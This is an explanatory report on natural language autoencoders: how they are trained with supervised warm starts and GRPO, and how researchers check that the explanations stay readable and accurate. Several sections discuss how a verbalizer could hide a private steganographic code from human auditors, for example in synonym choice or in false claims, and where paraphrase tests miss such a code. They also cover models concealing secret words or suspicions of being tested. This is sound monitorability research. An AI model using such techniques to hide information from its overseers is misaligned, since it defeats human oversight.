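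To measure the effect, Zhang and Turner took 1,000 new snippets and had Claude Opus 4.8 divide each explanation into claims and score each claim from 0 to 1 against the text. They told it to give partial credit generously and to skip any claim it could not check. They call claims that pass this test "plausible" rather than "true", because a claim can be right about the text without being right about the model's computation.

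| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE of the reconstructor after supervised training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after supervised training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA trained on false guesses started far behind the control in reconstruction and almost caught up, though more than 99% of its claims remained implausible. Reinforcement learning made its claims about the text slightly more accurate, but made the control's considerably less accurate.

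The two explanations look rather similar for one test snippet, an article on strength training that breaks off at "manual exer". The control's explanation describes marketing for rehabilitation equipment for elderly people, and the other NLA's describes a book about exercise for recovery programmes. Both explanations get the general subject and the fragment "exer" right, but nearly everything else in them is made up.

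After supervised training, the verbalizer's own loss was nearly the same for the two sets of guesses, at 1.39 for the ordinary ones and 1.43 for the false ones. Assuming natural logarithms, those losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 25% and 24% for each correct token. Zhang and Turner don't know why the gap is so small. Part of the reason may be that grammar, format and the preceding words determine much of any guess, so the loss depends only partly on what the verbalizer gets from the activation.

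### Why 0.61 is not a better warm start

Anthropic's score of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start measures the whole round trip from vector to text to vector. The 0.61 from Zhang and Turner's control looks remarkably high by comparison for a small model with little training data, but it measures only the reconstructor reading guesses that Claude wrote.

A later baseline run that again used ordinary guesses confirms this. Its round-trip FVE after supervised training was 0.35, in the middle of Anthropic's range.

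Claude's text gives better reconstructions at this stage because Claude has read the snippet and can quote it correctly. The verbalizer has only the vector to work from and has been trained briefly, so it makes mistakes, and the reconstructor has been trained only on Claude's text. After reinforcement learning, the finished control, at 0.70, rebuilds activations more accurately from the verbalizer's text than the warm-started reconstructor did from Claude's, although hardly any of the verbalizer's claims are plausible. Some of that improvement comes from further training of the reconstructor, which learns to interpret the verbalizer's style.

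### How false text can carry the information

Zhang and Turner suggest two possible reasons why implausible explanations reconstruct activations so well. One is that a few correct elements are enough, especially the quotation of the final token. Earlier work had found that deleting the last paragraph of an explanation ruins the reconstruction, but deleting the other two barely affects it. Zhang and Turner tested this idea by training an NLA on only the last paragraph of each of Claude's guesses. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 iterations, close to the control's 0.70.

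The other hypothesis is that the false claims are themselves informative. Claude doesn't invent them at random, so a text about baking may lead to different false claims than a text about dogs, and a reconstructor that sees enough examples can learn which false claims go with which texts. Zhang and Turner compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference for a certain animal by training on numbers written by another model that has that preference.

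The reported figures suggest that the final token isn't the whole explanation. The false guesses almost always quoted it correctly, but the reconstructor reached only 0.33 with them, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary guesses, so the rest of an ordinary guess must have contributed a good deal at that stage. Reinforcement learning then closed most of the gap without making the claims much more plausible, so the verbalizer must have conveyed the missing information in other ways. It may have quoted longer or more useful fragments from the end of the text, or its false claims may have become more systematic. A run in which Claude also misquoted the final token would help separate these possibilities.

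Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that a false detail in an explanation can have very little effect on the reconstruction. Denamganaï took explanations from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and had another model falsify a single claim in each, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". On average, this increased the angle between the rebuilt vector and the original by 0.06 degrees, while substituting an explanation of a different conversation increased it by almost 24 degrees. The reconstructor ranked the original explanation above the falsified one about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but with only 35 conversations the difference could be due to chance. The verbalizer therefore gets almost the same reward for a wrong detail as for the right one, provided both are on the same subject. The edits changed only a word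 or two, so they do not show what happens when every claim is false.

### How far the results reach

Zhang and Turner point out that they used a small training set and one small, fairly dated model. Even their control makes far fewer plausible claims than Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6. Their control also got worse during training, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. The decline may therefore be a problem of small models with short explanations. Zhang and Turner conclude that their results, if they hold at larger scale, cast doubt on the usefulness of NLAs.

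Reinforcement learning can make explanations more useful for some tasks even as their plausible claims decline, because an explanation can get most details of a text wrong and still mention the fact an auditor is looking for. Bazzani and Mossing tested their Qwen3-8B NLAs on tasks such as identifying a secret word that the target model had learned to conceal, or the native language of an essay's author. Scores on every task rose sharply in the first 100 iterations after the warm start, though some fell again later.

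A reader of Zhang and Turner's results asked what would happen if the warm start used the last few sentences or tokens of each snippet instead of Claude's descriptions. One of the two researchers tried this with the last 64 tokens. After supervised training, the reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.81 when given those exact tokens. But the verbalizer was very poor at recovering them from the activation, and the round trip scored 0.19, compared with 0.35 for the new baseline. After reinforcement learning, both NLAs had an FVE of 0.67.

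The quoting NLA writes something like a pastiche of a text instead of analysing it. Given an article in which a web developer warns a television network about a rival firm's scam, it wrote a paragraph about how hard it is to find a reliable web developer. Given a passage from Aristophanes about learning from one's enemies, it wrote an old-fashioned discourse on friendship that matched the passage's tone but not its theme, and ended by repeating the passage's last words.

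The researcher calls this a quick experiment and has little confidence in the details, including why the new baseline scored below the earlier 0.70. Their main conclusion is that many kinds of text allow good reconstruction, and that FVE does not track truth or usefulness particularly well. On Qwen2.5-7B, at least, the warm-start text determined whether the finished NLA wrote analyses, falsehoods or imitations, and the final scores differed by no more than 0.03.

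## Joint training by regression and reinforcement learning

During the warm start, the verbalizer and the reconstructor learn separately, from text that Claude wrote. In the main stage, the reconstructor learns from the verbalizer's explanations, and the verbalizer gets a reward that depends on how well the reconstructor can rebuild Claude's activations from them.

This stage needs activations but no guesses from Claude, so the reason for keeping most conversations out of the warm start no longer applies. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took half of the activations from chats, but they trained the Claude NLAs almost entirely on raw text. In the few transcripts they included, the target model was processing an earlier model's answers. Auditors mostly apply these NLAs to the target's own conversations, which differ from most of the training text.

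### One training step

Each step of the training loop in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues runs as follows:

1. The code draws a batch of activations.
2. The verbalizer writes a group of explanations for each activation, sampling at temperature 1.
3. The reconstructor turns every explanation into a vector.
4. The code measures the squared distance between each rebuilt vector and the original activation.
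5. The code updates both models at once, using the same explanations and distances.

The two updates serve a single objective. Let *p*(*z* | *h*) be the probability that the verbalizer writes the explanation *z* when given the activation *h*, and let *R*(*z*) be the vector that the reconstructor produces from *z*. The verbalizer's weights are φ and the reconstructor's are θ. Training tries to minimise

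loss(φ, θ) = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *h* comes from the corpus and *z* is a random draw from *p*(*z* | *h*). The weights θ affect the loss through the rebuilt vector *R*(*z*). The weights φ affect it only by changing which explanations the verbalizer is likely to write. Because of this difference, the two models need different training methods.

### Regression for the reconstructor

Every explanation that reaches the reconstructor comes with a correct answer, namely the activation that the verbalizer was describing. The reconstructor can therefore learn by ordinary regression, as it did in the warm start. The code computes the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each weight, and moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

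gradient for θ = average of ∇θ ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

The update treats the explanation as fixed text and sends no signal back to the verbalizer.

The reconstructor adapts to whatever the verbalizer tends to write, true or false. Suppose the verbalizer calls every recipe a "food blog", including recipes from printed books. The reconstructor is then trained on "food blog" paired with activations from all kinds of recipes, and learns to produce a vector that suits recipes in general. The phrase then works well for reconstruction, so training does not push the verbalizer to stop using it.

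### A reward for the verbalizer

Training software computes a gradient by working backwards through the calculation that produced the loss. This fails at the step where the verbalizer picks a word. Suppose it gives "spider" a probability of 0.300 and then draws that word. If a small change in its weights raised the probability to 0.301, the drawn word would stay the same, and so would the rebuilt vector and the loss. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the way around this problem.

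Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each explanation. Here the score, or reward, is the negative of the loss:

*r*(*h*, *z*) = −‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

A sampled word does not change smoothly with the weights, but its probability does. A standard identity makes use of this:

gradient of the average reward for φ = average of *r*(*h*, *z*) · ∇φ log *p*(*z* | *h*)

The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make the explanation *z* more likely. The code samples explanations, scores them, and moves the weights along each explanation's direction in proportion to its reward. Each update treats the reconstructor as a fixed scorer, although the reconstructor changes from one step to the next.

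Using these rewards directly would make training very noisy. They are never positive, so the code would reduce the probability of every sampled explanation, and reduce the probability of bad ones more. Subtracting a baseline, a number that does not depend on the explanation, leaves the average gradient unchanged and can greatly reduce the noise. A good baseline must reflect how hard each activation is to rebuild, because a reward of −0.30 may be excellent for one activation and poor for another.

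### Comparing explanations within a group

For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO, an older method, trains an additional network to predict the reward and uses the prediction as the baseline. GRPO instead compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. As *OR Else* (2026) points out, this avoids training and storing the extra network. That helps when two large models are already being trained.

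GRPO converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The following example is invented. The verbalizer writes four explanations of the activation at "has" in the prompt about the animal that spins webs:

| Main content of the explanation | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A near-quotation of the prompt | −0.10 | +1.34 |
| Facts about animals, with a body part expected next | −0.20 | +0.45 |
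| A spider and the number eight | −0.30 | −0.45 |
| A children's story about insects | −0.40 | −1.34 |

The mean reward is −0.25. The four rewards differ from it by 0.15, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.15, so the standard deviation is

√((0.15² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.15²) / 4) ≈ 0.112

Dividing by this standard deviation gives the advantages in the table. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines it this way, dividing the sum of squares by the group size. Some software divides by one less than the group size, which would give advantages of ±1.16 and ±0.39.

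The update makes the first two explanations more likely and the last two less likely. If the model has inferred "spider", an auditor would learn the most from the third explanation, but training discourages it because its reconstruction was below average for the group.

GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the verbalizer. For each token, the code divides the current probability by the probability at the time of sampling, and the objective in *DeepSeekMath* uses the smaller of two products:

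min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage)

The code clips the ratio to a set range around 1, such as 0.8 to 1.2. Once a token in a good explanation has become 1.2 times as likely, making it even more likely no longer improves the objective for that batch. Clipping matters mainly when the code takes several gradient steps on the same samples. With one step per batch, as in Anthropic's description of the loop, the ratio is still 1 when the code computes the gradient.

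### What the comparison can and cannot teach

The reconstruction reward applies to an explanation as a whole, so all of its tokens get the same advantage. If a good explanation contains an invented name, the update makes the name more likely along with everything else. Over many groups, though, a detail that doesn't affect the reconstruction appears about as often in above-average explanations as in below-average ones, so the updates roughly cancel and training doesn't favour the detail. Training doesn't discourage the detail either, unless it makes the reconstruction worse or takes up tokens that could carry something useful.

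Dividing by the standard deviation also means that the size of the differences within a group hardly matters. Rewards of −0.200, −0.201, −0.202 and −0.203 produce the same four advantages as in the table. In practice, code adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by a number close to zero, as *OR Else* explains. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the extra weight on groups with little variation as one of GRPO's biases. For an NLA, a slight difference in wording can therefore get the same weight as the difference between a right and a wrong subject.

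Small differences are probably common. In one late phase of training, Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true claims that could raise or lower the total by at most 0.0213. They chose this limit so that the added reward would account for about half of the variance in the total. The standard deviation of the reconstruction reward must therefore have been at most about 0.02, far below the 0.112 in the example.

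Finally, GRPO can only choose among explanations that the verbalizer actually writes. Suppose that an activation encodes a suspicion of being tested, and that mentioning it would help the reconstruction. If the verbalizer mentions it with probability *q*, the chance that it appears at least once in a group of eight is

1 − (1 − *q*)⁸

This is 57% for *q* = 0.1, about 8% for *q* = 0.01, and less than 1% for *q* = 0.001. A fact that the warm-started verbalizer almost never mentions may therefore go unrewarded for a long time, even if mentioning it would help a lot.

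Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued the training of two released NLAs to get the verbalizers to name a secret word that a fine-tuned model was concealing. They added a bonus to the reward of any explanation containing the word. The training compared rewards within groups of eight explanations, so the bonus had no effect if all eight contained the word or if none did. They therefore trained on token positions where the original NLA found the word some of the time.

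### The penalty for drifting from the warm start

To keep the explanations in fluent English, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The verbalizer then maximises

average reward − β × KL

where

KL = average of log (*p*(*z* | *h*) / *p*₀(*z* | *h*))

Here *p*₀ is the probability that the warm-started verbalizer assigns to the same explanation. The average is over explanations the current verbalizer generates, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

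The penalty discourages strange new text much more than it discourages dropping familiar phrases. When the current verbalizer writes a word whose probability has doubled since the warm start, the word contributes log 2, or about 0.69. If it now always writes a garbled string that used to have a probability of one in a million, the string contributes about 13.8. But if the verbalizer used a certain phrase in half of its explanations and now never does, the total penalty is only about 0.69, provided the relative probabilities of the other explanations stay the same, because each of those explanations has become twice as likely.

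The strength of the penalty also depends on where the code applies it. *DeepSeekMath* adds it directly to the training loss instead of the reward, to avoid complicating the calculation of advantages. The advantages then have a standard size, and the balance between reconstruction and fluency does not change when the reward differences within a group shrink.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the penalty preserves fluency through training. It does not directly improve accuracy, because it does not penalize a false sentence that the warm-started verbalizer was just as likely to write. It also favours the warm-started verbalizer's style.

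### The logarithmic reward

Anthropic's second change to the basic method is to take the logarithm of the loss:

*r*(*h*, *z*) = −log ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

The best explanation in a group is still the best, but the gaps between explanations change. Halving the loss from 0.4 to 0.2 now earns as much as halving it from 0.2 to 0.1. In the spider example, the advantages become +1.53, +0.19, −0.58 and −1.14, so the top explanation gets more of the credit and the second gets less. (Taking the logarithm of the distance instead of its square would halve every reward, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel this.)

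Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the logarithm because rare activations with very large norms in Gemma-3-27B caused enormous errors. If the losses in a group are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 40, the first three explanations all get an advantage of about +0.58 without the logarithm, so the update hardly distinguishes between them. With the logarithm, they get +0.82, +0.53 and +0.36.

The logarithm no longer serves this purpose because the team now rescales every activation first. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training converged more slowly, and scores were slightly lower on measures involving chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But at the same FVE, the explanations scored substantially higher for writing quality and coherence. The team concludes that dropping the logarithm may be an improvement. Bazzani and Mossing use the plain negative loss.

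One possible reason the logarithm affects the writing is that it weakens the KL penalty. When the loss is about 0.15, a difference of 0.01 in the loss becomes a difference of about 0.07 in the logarithmic reward. If β is unchanged, the penalty then has about a seventh of the relative weight it would have without the logarithm, and even less as the loss falls. Removing the logarithm would restore the penalty's weight, which fits both the better writing and the slower convergence.

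This explanation holds only if the code does not standardise the rewards before combining them with the penalty. Under standard GRPO, the logarithm makes little difference when the losses in a group are close together. For losses of 0.14, 0.15, 0.16 and 0.17, for example, the advantages are +1.37, +0.42, −0.47 and −1.31, almost the same as without the logarithm.

### How the score rises and what training costs

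Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the FVE grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling adds about the same amount. If going from 100 to 200 steps raised the FVE by 0.04, the next 0.04 would take another 200 steps, and the one after that another 400. The Claude NLAs finished training with an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on the training budget.

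The NLAs for Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5 improved at a similar rate, while the one for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout. All three used the same training text, but the team chose the other settings and the amount of compute pragmatically for each model, so the lower FVE for Opus 4.6 does not show that larger models are harder to explain.

For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on two machines with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, or 576 chip-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The 576 chip-hours do not include the warm start, for which Claude also has to write several hundred thousand guesses. The team warns that the whole procedure may take too much time and compute for the largest models.

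Part of the computation comes from the number of models involved. Training updates the weights of both the verbalizer and the reconstructor, and the KL penalty also requires the probabilities that the warm-started verbalizer would have given. Writing the explanations is also slow, because the verbalizer produces them one token at a time, whereas the reconstructor can process a finished explanation in a single pass.

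### A recipe for Qwen3-8B

Bazzani and Mossing have released their training code and list the settings for their NLAs on Qwen3-8B:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Activation | Residual stream at layer 24, one token position |
| Text | FineWeb, a public collection of web pages |
| Warm-start guesses | 5 positions in each of 100,000 documents, by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Learning rate in the warm start | 0.00001 |
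| Learning rate in joint training | 0.000005 for both models |
| Reward | Negative squared error, without the logarithm |
| Batch | 256 activations, 8 explanations of each |
| Length of joint training | 500 iterations |
| KL coefficient β | 0.01, relative to the run's starting checkpoint |
| Token limits | 300 for the context, 150 for the response |
| Repetitions | 3 runs with different random seeds |

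The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move in each update, is half as large in joint training as in the warm start. The repeated runs matter because identical settings can produce somewhat different NLAs, so a single run cannot show whether a change to the recipe made the difference.

With the settings in the table, each iteration produces eight explanations for each of 256 activations, or 2,048 explanations. A run of 500 iterations therefore produces about a million explanations, totaling up to 154 million tokens. These describe at most 128,000 different activations, about a quarter of the number in the warm start.

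Some of the NLA's auditing abilities decline after the first hundred iterations even though the reward keeps improving, so five hundred may not be the best stopping point. Saving checkpoints and testing them on the intended task would help a builder choose when to stop.

### The released NLAs

Researchers can download trained NLAs from kitft for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. In September 2026, Torrielli and colleagues wrote that these were the only open-weight models with released NLAs. They also found that the released verbalizers write about 130 tokens per activation on average and never more than 150. The Claude verbalizers write far more, so results from the open NLAs do not necessarily apply to them.

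The download page for the Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer lists its text sources as WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and Ultra-FineWeb, a filtered set of web pages. kitft states there that the verbalizer and reconstructor belong together. The two are trained jointly, so a reconstructor from another run would have learned to interpret a different verbalizer's habits. kitft also warns that the models are no longer useful for ordinary language tasks.

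Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, runs the NLAs for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B so that people can try them without their own hardware. Researchers can also send requests from their own programs. The default limit is 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens, or at most 1,920 explanations an hour. The site also accepts NLAs from other builders.

Independent versions can differ from Anthropic's in their training as well as their choice of model. For example, ceselder's Qwen3-8B verbalizer has had only the warm start, which was 1,000 steps of supervised training. It writes explanations in the usual style, but without reinforcement learning, it was never rewarded for writing text from which a reconstructor could rebuild the activation.

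## Checking that the explanations stay readable English

The reconstruction loss compares only vectors, so any text that leads to the right vector earns the full reward, even if no person could understand it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues name two ways this could have made training go wrong. The verbalizer might develop a code that only the reconstructor can interpret, or it might copy out the text that the target model was processing. Both would give good reconstructions, but an auditor could not read the code and would learn nothing from the copy that wasn't already in the transcript.

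### How a private code could arise

Denamganaï compares NLA training to a signalling game, an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. One player observes something and sends a signal, the other player acts on the signal, and both win if the action suits what the first player observed. A signal means whatever the two players have settled on. The verbalizer and the reconstructor adapt to each other throughout joint training, but the auditor who later reads the explanations has no part in it. The words could therefore come to mean something different to the reconstructor than to the auditor.

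Abandoning English could also improve the reconstruction. With a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, which has 50,257 tokens, each token can carry up to about 15.6 bits. A token of English prose usually carries only a few bits, because the preceding words make it fairly predictable. Within a limit of 150 or 500 tokens, text without grammar could in principle hold much more information about the activation than English could. This may be why the FVE kept rising in the early runs without a warm start, even as the text became garbled.

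Garbled text is easy to notice, but steganography, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text, is harder to detect. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "mentions" whenever the source was a website and "refers to" whenever it was a book. A reader would treat the two as synonyms, but the reconstructor could learn to use the difference.

The KL penalty guards against garbled text better than it guards against a hidden code, though Šekrst and Geld credit it with keeping out text that only the reconstructor can use. A code could rely on choices between synonyms that the warm-started verbalizer used equally often, and such a choice adds very little to the penalty compared with a garbled string. Explanations could therefore be fluent and still contain a code.

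### Rewriting the explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for hidden information by rewriting an explanation, giving the new version to the reconstructor, and measuring how far the FVE falls. If the rewrite keeps the meaning, the FVE should fall only slightly when the reconstructor relies on that meaning, but sharply when it relies on the exact wording or the order of the points, which the rewrite changes. In the invented example, a paraphrase might replace both "mentions" and "refers to" with "discusses", and the reconstructor could then no longer distinguish websites from books.

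The team used five kinds of rewriting:

| Change to the explanation | What it disrupts or removes | Fall in FVE |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the bullet points | The order of the points | Small |
| Paraphrase | The choice of words | Small |
| Translate into French | Nearly all of the English wording | Small |
| Rewrite for coherence | Claims that contradict one another | Substantial |
| Summarize in two or three sentences | Most of the detail | Substantial |

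The drop in FVE from shuffling, paraphrasing and translating the explanations also did not grow during training. If the explanations contained a useful hidden code, reinforcement learning would be expected to strengthen it, and rewriting would then lower FVE more at later checkpoints. The team concludes that there is little evidence of steganography in its NLAs.

The drops in FVE for coherence rewrites and summaries are harder to interpret. Both kinds of rewriting remove content that anyone could read in the original, so the FVE should fall whether or not the explanations contain a code. The drops may have grown late in training. If so, a code could be developing, or later explanations could contain more detail or more contradictions for the rewriting to remove.

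Removing contradictions hurts the reconstruction, and the explanation that Bazzani and Mossing published for the announcement of a Korean-language event at Cornell suggests how this could happen. It attributes the presentation to a student organization at UC Berkeley and then refers to a Korean language club at Loyola Chicago. Both universities are wrong and they contradict each other, but a reconstructor might combine them into something like "an American university", which is correct. A coherent version would have to choose one of the two, and might lead to a vector that is too specific to the wrong place. If so, the reconstructor interprets ordinary words differently from a human reader, even without a secret code.

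The rewriting tests can't detect every kind of private code. Paraphrasing and translation are supposed to preserve an explanation's claims, so they would also preserve a code based on which claims it makes. Zhang and Turner's NLA trained on false guesses may have such a code if its false claims vary systematically with the source text. Translating its explanations into French would leave that code intact.

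The FVE is also poor at detecting a code for something that makes up only a small part of the activation. A suspicion of being tested might be one example. If the verbalizer conveyed that suspicion only through its choice of synonyms, a paraphrase would erase it and barely change the FVE. The small drops in FVE are therefore good evidence that most of the reconstruction doesn't depend on a code in the wording, but weaker evidence about any single fact.

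### An outside check on a released NLA

Denamganaï tested one of the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B in a similar way. The test was a control for an experiment in which an outside model edited explanations to make them false. If the verbalizer and the reconstructor had developed their own dialect, the reconstructor might have handled the edited text badly because of its style rather than its content. Denamganaï had predicted that such a dialect would exist.

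An ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rewrote explanations from 60 conversations. A light version changed only the vocabulary and a heavy version also changed the structure, but both had to preserve every claim. Denamganaï then measured how far the rebuilt vector moved, relative to the effect of substituting an explanation of a different conversation:

damage = angle between *R*(*z*) and *R*(*z*′) / angle between *R*(*z*) and *R*(*y*)

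Here *z* is the original explanation, *z*′ the rewritten one, *y* the explanation of another conversation, and *R* the reconstructor. A damage of 0 means the rewrite made no difference, and 1 means it was as disruptive as replacing *z* with *y*.

The median damage was 0.021, or 2.1% of the distance to another activation's explanation. Denamganaï also used the rebuilt vector to pick out the right activation from a set of 40, and succeeded 91.7% of the time both before and after the rewriting. The prediction that the explanations would use a private dialect was wrong, at least for the typical explanation.

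Shuffling the individual words of an explanation caused damage of 0.152, about seven times as much. Denamganaï infers that any shared convention concerns the order of words rather than the choice of words. But scrambling an ordinary English sentence also removes some of its meaning, so this result has the same weakness as Anthropic's summaries. Anthropic's shuffling test moved whole bullet points and left the sentences intact.

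Two other results point to a small remaining convention. Denamganaï compared the outside model's paraphrases with substitutions that the verbalizer itself considered likely, matching the amount of changed wording. The paraphrases were meant to preserve the meaning, but they caused 0.073 more damage, with a standard error of 0.034. Also, 5% of the rewrites had damage above 0.25 even though an automated judge had approved them as faithful, and Denamganaï could not identify them by reading. These are only a handful of cases from 60 conversations, so they may include mistakes by the judge.

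The low median is also less reassuring than it looks, because the procedure preserved quotations word for word. The final paragraph of an explanation contributes most to reconstruction and usually quotes the end of the source text, so the rewriting may have left the most useful words unchanged. The outside model also shares its pretraining with the verbalizer, and, as Denamganaï acknowledges, a pattern that both models learned there could remain after the rewriting.

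### Copying the input

Training especially favours copying the original prompt because the reconstructor is a fine-tuned copy of the target model, so reading that prompt would put it into almost the right internal state. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev considered replacing the reconstructor with a separate model of activations, which might benefit less from the original text, but was unsure whether this would help or how to make such a model respond to text.

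The verbalizer in Anthropic's NLAs can't copy a whole training passage into its explanation, because the passages are longer than the token limit on explanations. It also has to recover the text from a single vector, which holds only part of it. It can still quote a short stretch, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that copied sentences don't dominate the explanations. The limit is less strict in some other projects. With Bazzani and Mossing's settings, an explanation could hold half of even the longest source passage.

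In one experiment, Anthropic trained an NLA whose verbalizer receives the activations from 12 consecutive positions, while the reconstructor still has to rebuild only the last one. This makes the exact text much easier to recover, because each activation reflects the token at its own position. On average, the explanations quote 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source, almost the full window, compared with 2.8 for the baseline NLA, which receives one activation. When the baseline tries to quote the ending of the Cornell example, "raise awareness of", it mostly gets only the last two words right.

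Such a quotation could account for most of the score. The reconstructor that Bazzani and Mossing trained on the last 12 tokens alone reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full 12-position NLA. The rest of the explanation still helps, reducing the unexplained variance from 0.36 to about 0.20.

Bazzani and Mossing nevertheless conclude that copying is not currently a major problem. The 12-position NLA was better than a comparable NLA at revealing when a book was written, but worse early in training at revealing a secret word. Most other tests showed no clear difference. Quoting 11 tokens uses less than a tenth of a 150-token explanation, leaving plenty of room for other content, though a window wider than 12 tokens might leave less.

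### The decline in writing quality

Even without a code or extensive copying, the explanations become harder to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues graded the writing at successive checkpoints and found that its quality declined steadily throughout reinforcement learning, which matched their impression of the later explanations. This did not surprise them, since the reward does not directly favour good writing. The KL penalty keeps the text recognisably English, but still lets its quality decline gradually in exchange for better reconstruction.

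An explanation from Bazzani and Mossing's baseline after 500 iterations is an example of this. The source text is a web page that ends in a list of music genres. The last paragraph of the explanation strings together fragments of invented tag lists, several of which include "psychedelic", and hardly forms a sentence. A reader can still tell that the text is a list of genres and that another genre probably comes next.

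This poor writing could be an early stage of a private code, or it could be compression, with the verbalizer dropping connecting words to make room for content. The rewriting tests favour compression. If the text were turning into a code, paraphrasing should have become more damaging as the writing got worse, but it did not. Compression would also help explain why summaries may have become more damaging late in training, because cutting a denser explanation to two or three sentences loses more content.

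### What more training could do

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that with enough optimization pressure, training would likely degenerate into steganography eventually, and the explanations would stop being readable. They have not observed this in their runs. They say copying could also emerge.

A weaker KL penalty would do less to discourage a code, and a higher token limit would leave more room for quotations. The FVE rises in both cases, so it can't be used to detect either problem. A builder who trains for longer or changes these settings would need to repeat the rewriting tests and count the quoted tokens at each checkpoint.

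Someone training an NLA could also try to keep the verbalizer from developing a code by having an unrelated model paraphrase every explanation before the reconstructor receives it. Hiding information in the choice of synonyms would then earn little reward. But the verbalizer might learn to put that information into claims that survive paraphrasing. The paraphrase test would also no longer be an independent check, because training would have optimized the NLA to pass it.

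## Checking what explanations say about the input text

An explanation can be readable and still be wrong. In one case study, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a rhyming couplet about someone who grabs a carrot. Some explanations referred to an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that was not in the prompt. The team calls such errors confabulations, meaning fluent claims that are false or unsupported.

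Anyone with the prompt can catch an explanation's errors about the input text. Claims about the model's own reasoning are much harder to check, so errors about the text are a useful but imperfect indication of how far to trust a verbalizer. A verbalizer could be more accurate about one kind of claim than the other.

### Themes hold up better than details

To study these errors, the team ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on text similar to pretraining data. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the verifiable claims from each explanation and judged how specific each claim was and whether the input text supported it. Haiku was generally reliable but sometimes put a claim in the wrong category.

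The team found that thematic claims were right more often than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, a thematic claim might be that the content concerns the records of the Joseon dynasty. A more specific claim names an entity, such as the historical figure Jungjong, and a still more specific one gives a detail, such as an alleged quotation. Even the false claims were usually related to the text. In one case, the verbalizer made a small error by writing that the text mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which is the Korean title of the dynasty's royal annals.

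One likely reason for this pattern is that the activation holds the gist of a text better than its specific facts. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with probes, which are simple classifiers that read information directly from an activation. At the layer the released NLA uses, the probes' accuracy after correction for chance was about 6% for specific facts and 18% for the gist. The activation will therefore often not contain the name of a person in the text, but the warm start has trained the verbalizer to write names anyway.

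Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the explanations with the SAE features active on the same activations and found strong agreement. But SAE features tend to stand for broad concepts, so this agreement supports an explanation's themes but provides little evidence for its names and quotations.

### Error rates during training

The share of false claims stayed roughly flat while the Claude NLAs trained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning probably does not directly encourage confabulation.

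Results on smaller models are less favourable. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and the Swiss open model Apertus-v1.5-8B. They had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash split each explanation into individual claims and compare them with the source text. DeepSeek had to quote the relevant passage to mark a claim as supported or contradicted, and it marked all other claims as unsupported. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose along with the FVE in all three models.

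They also tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released:

| Released NLA | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Tokens in such claims | Continuations identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

For the last column, a judge given only the explanation had to pick the true next 32 tokens of the text from ten candidates. The judge almost always succeeded, even though at least three-quarters of the claims in the explanations lacked support.

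The same training that added false claims to the explanations also added information that distinguished one text from another. Lek and colleagues used pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked the judge who had lent the book. After the warm start, the judge typically gave the correct answer 1.8 to 3 times as much probability with the right explanation as with the explanation of the other text. A few hundred updates later, the ratio was between 3.3 and 11.

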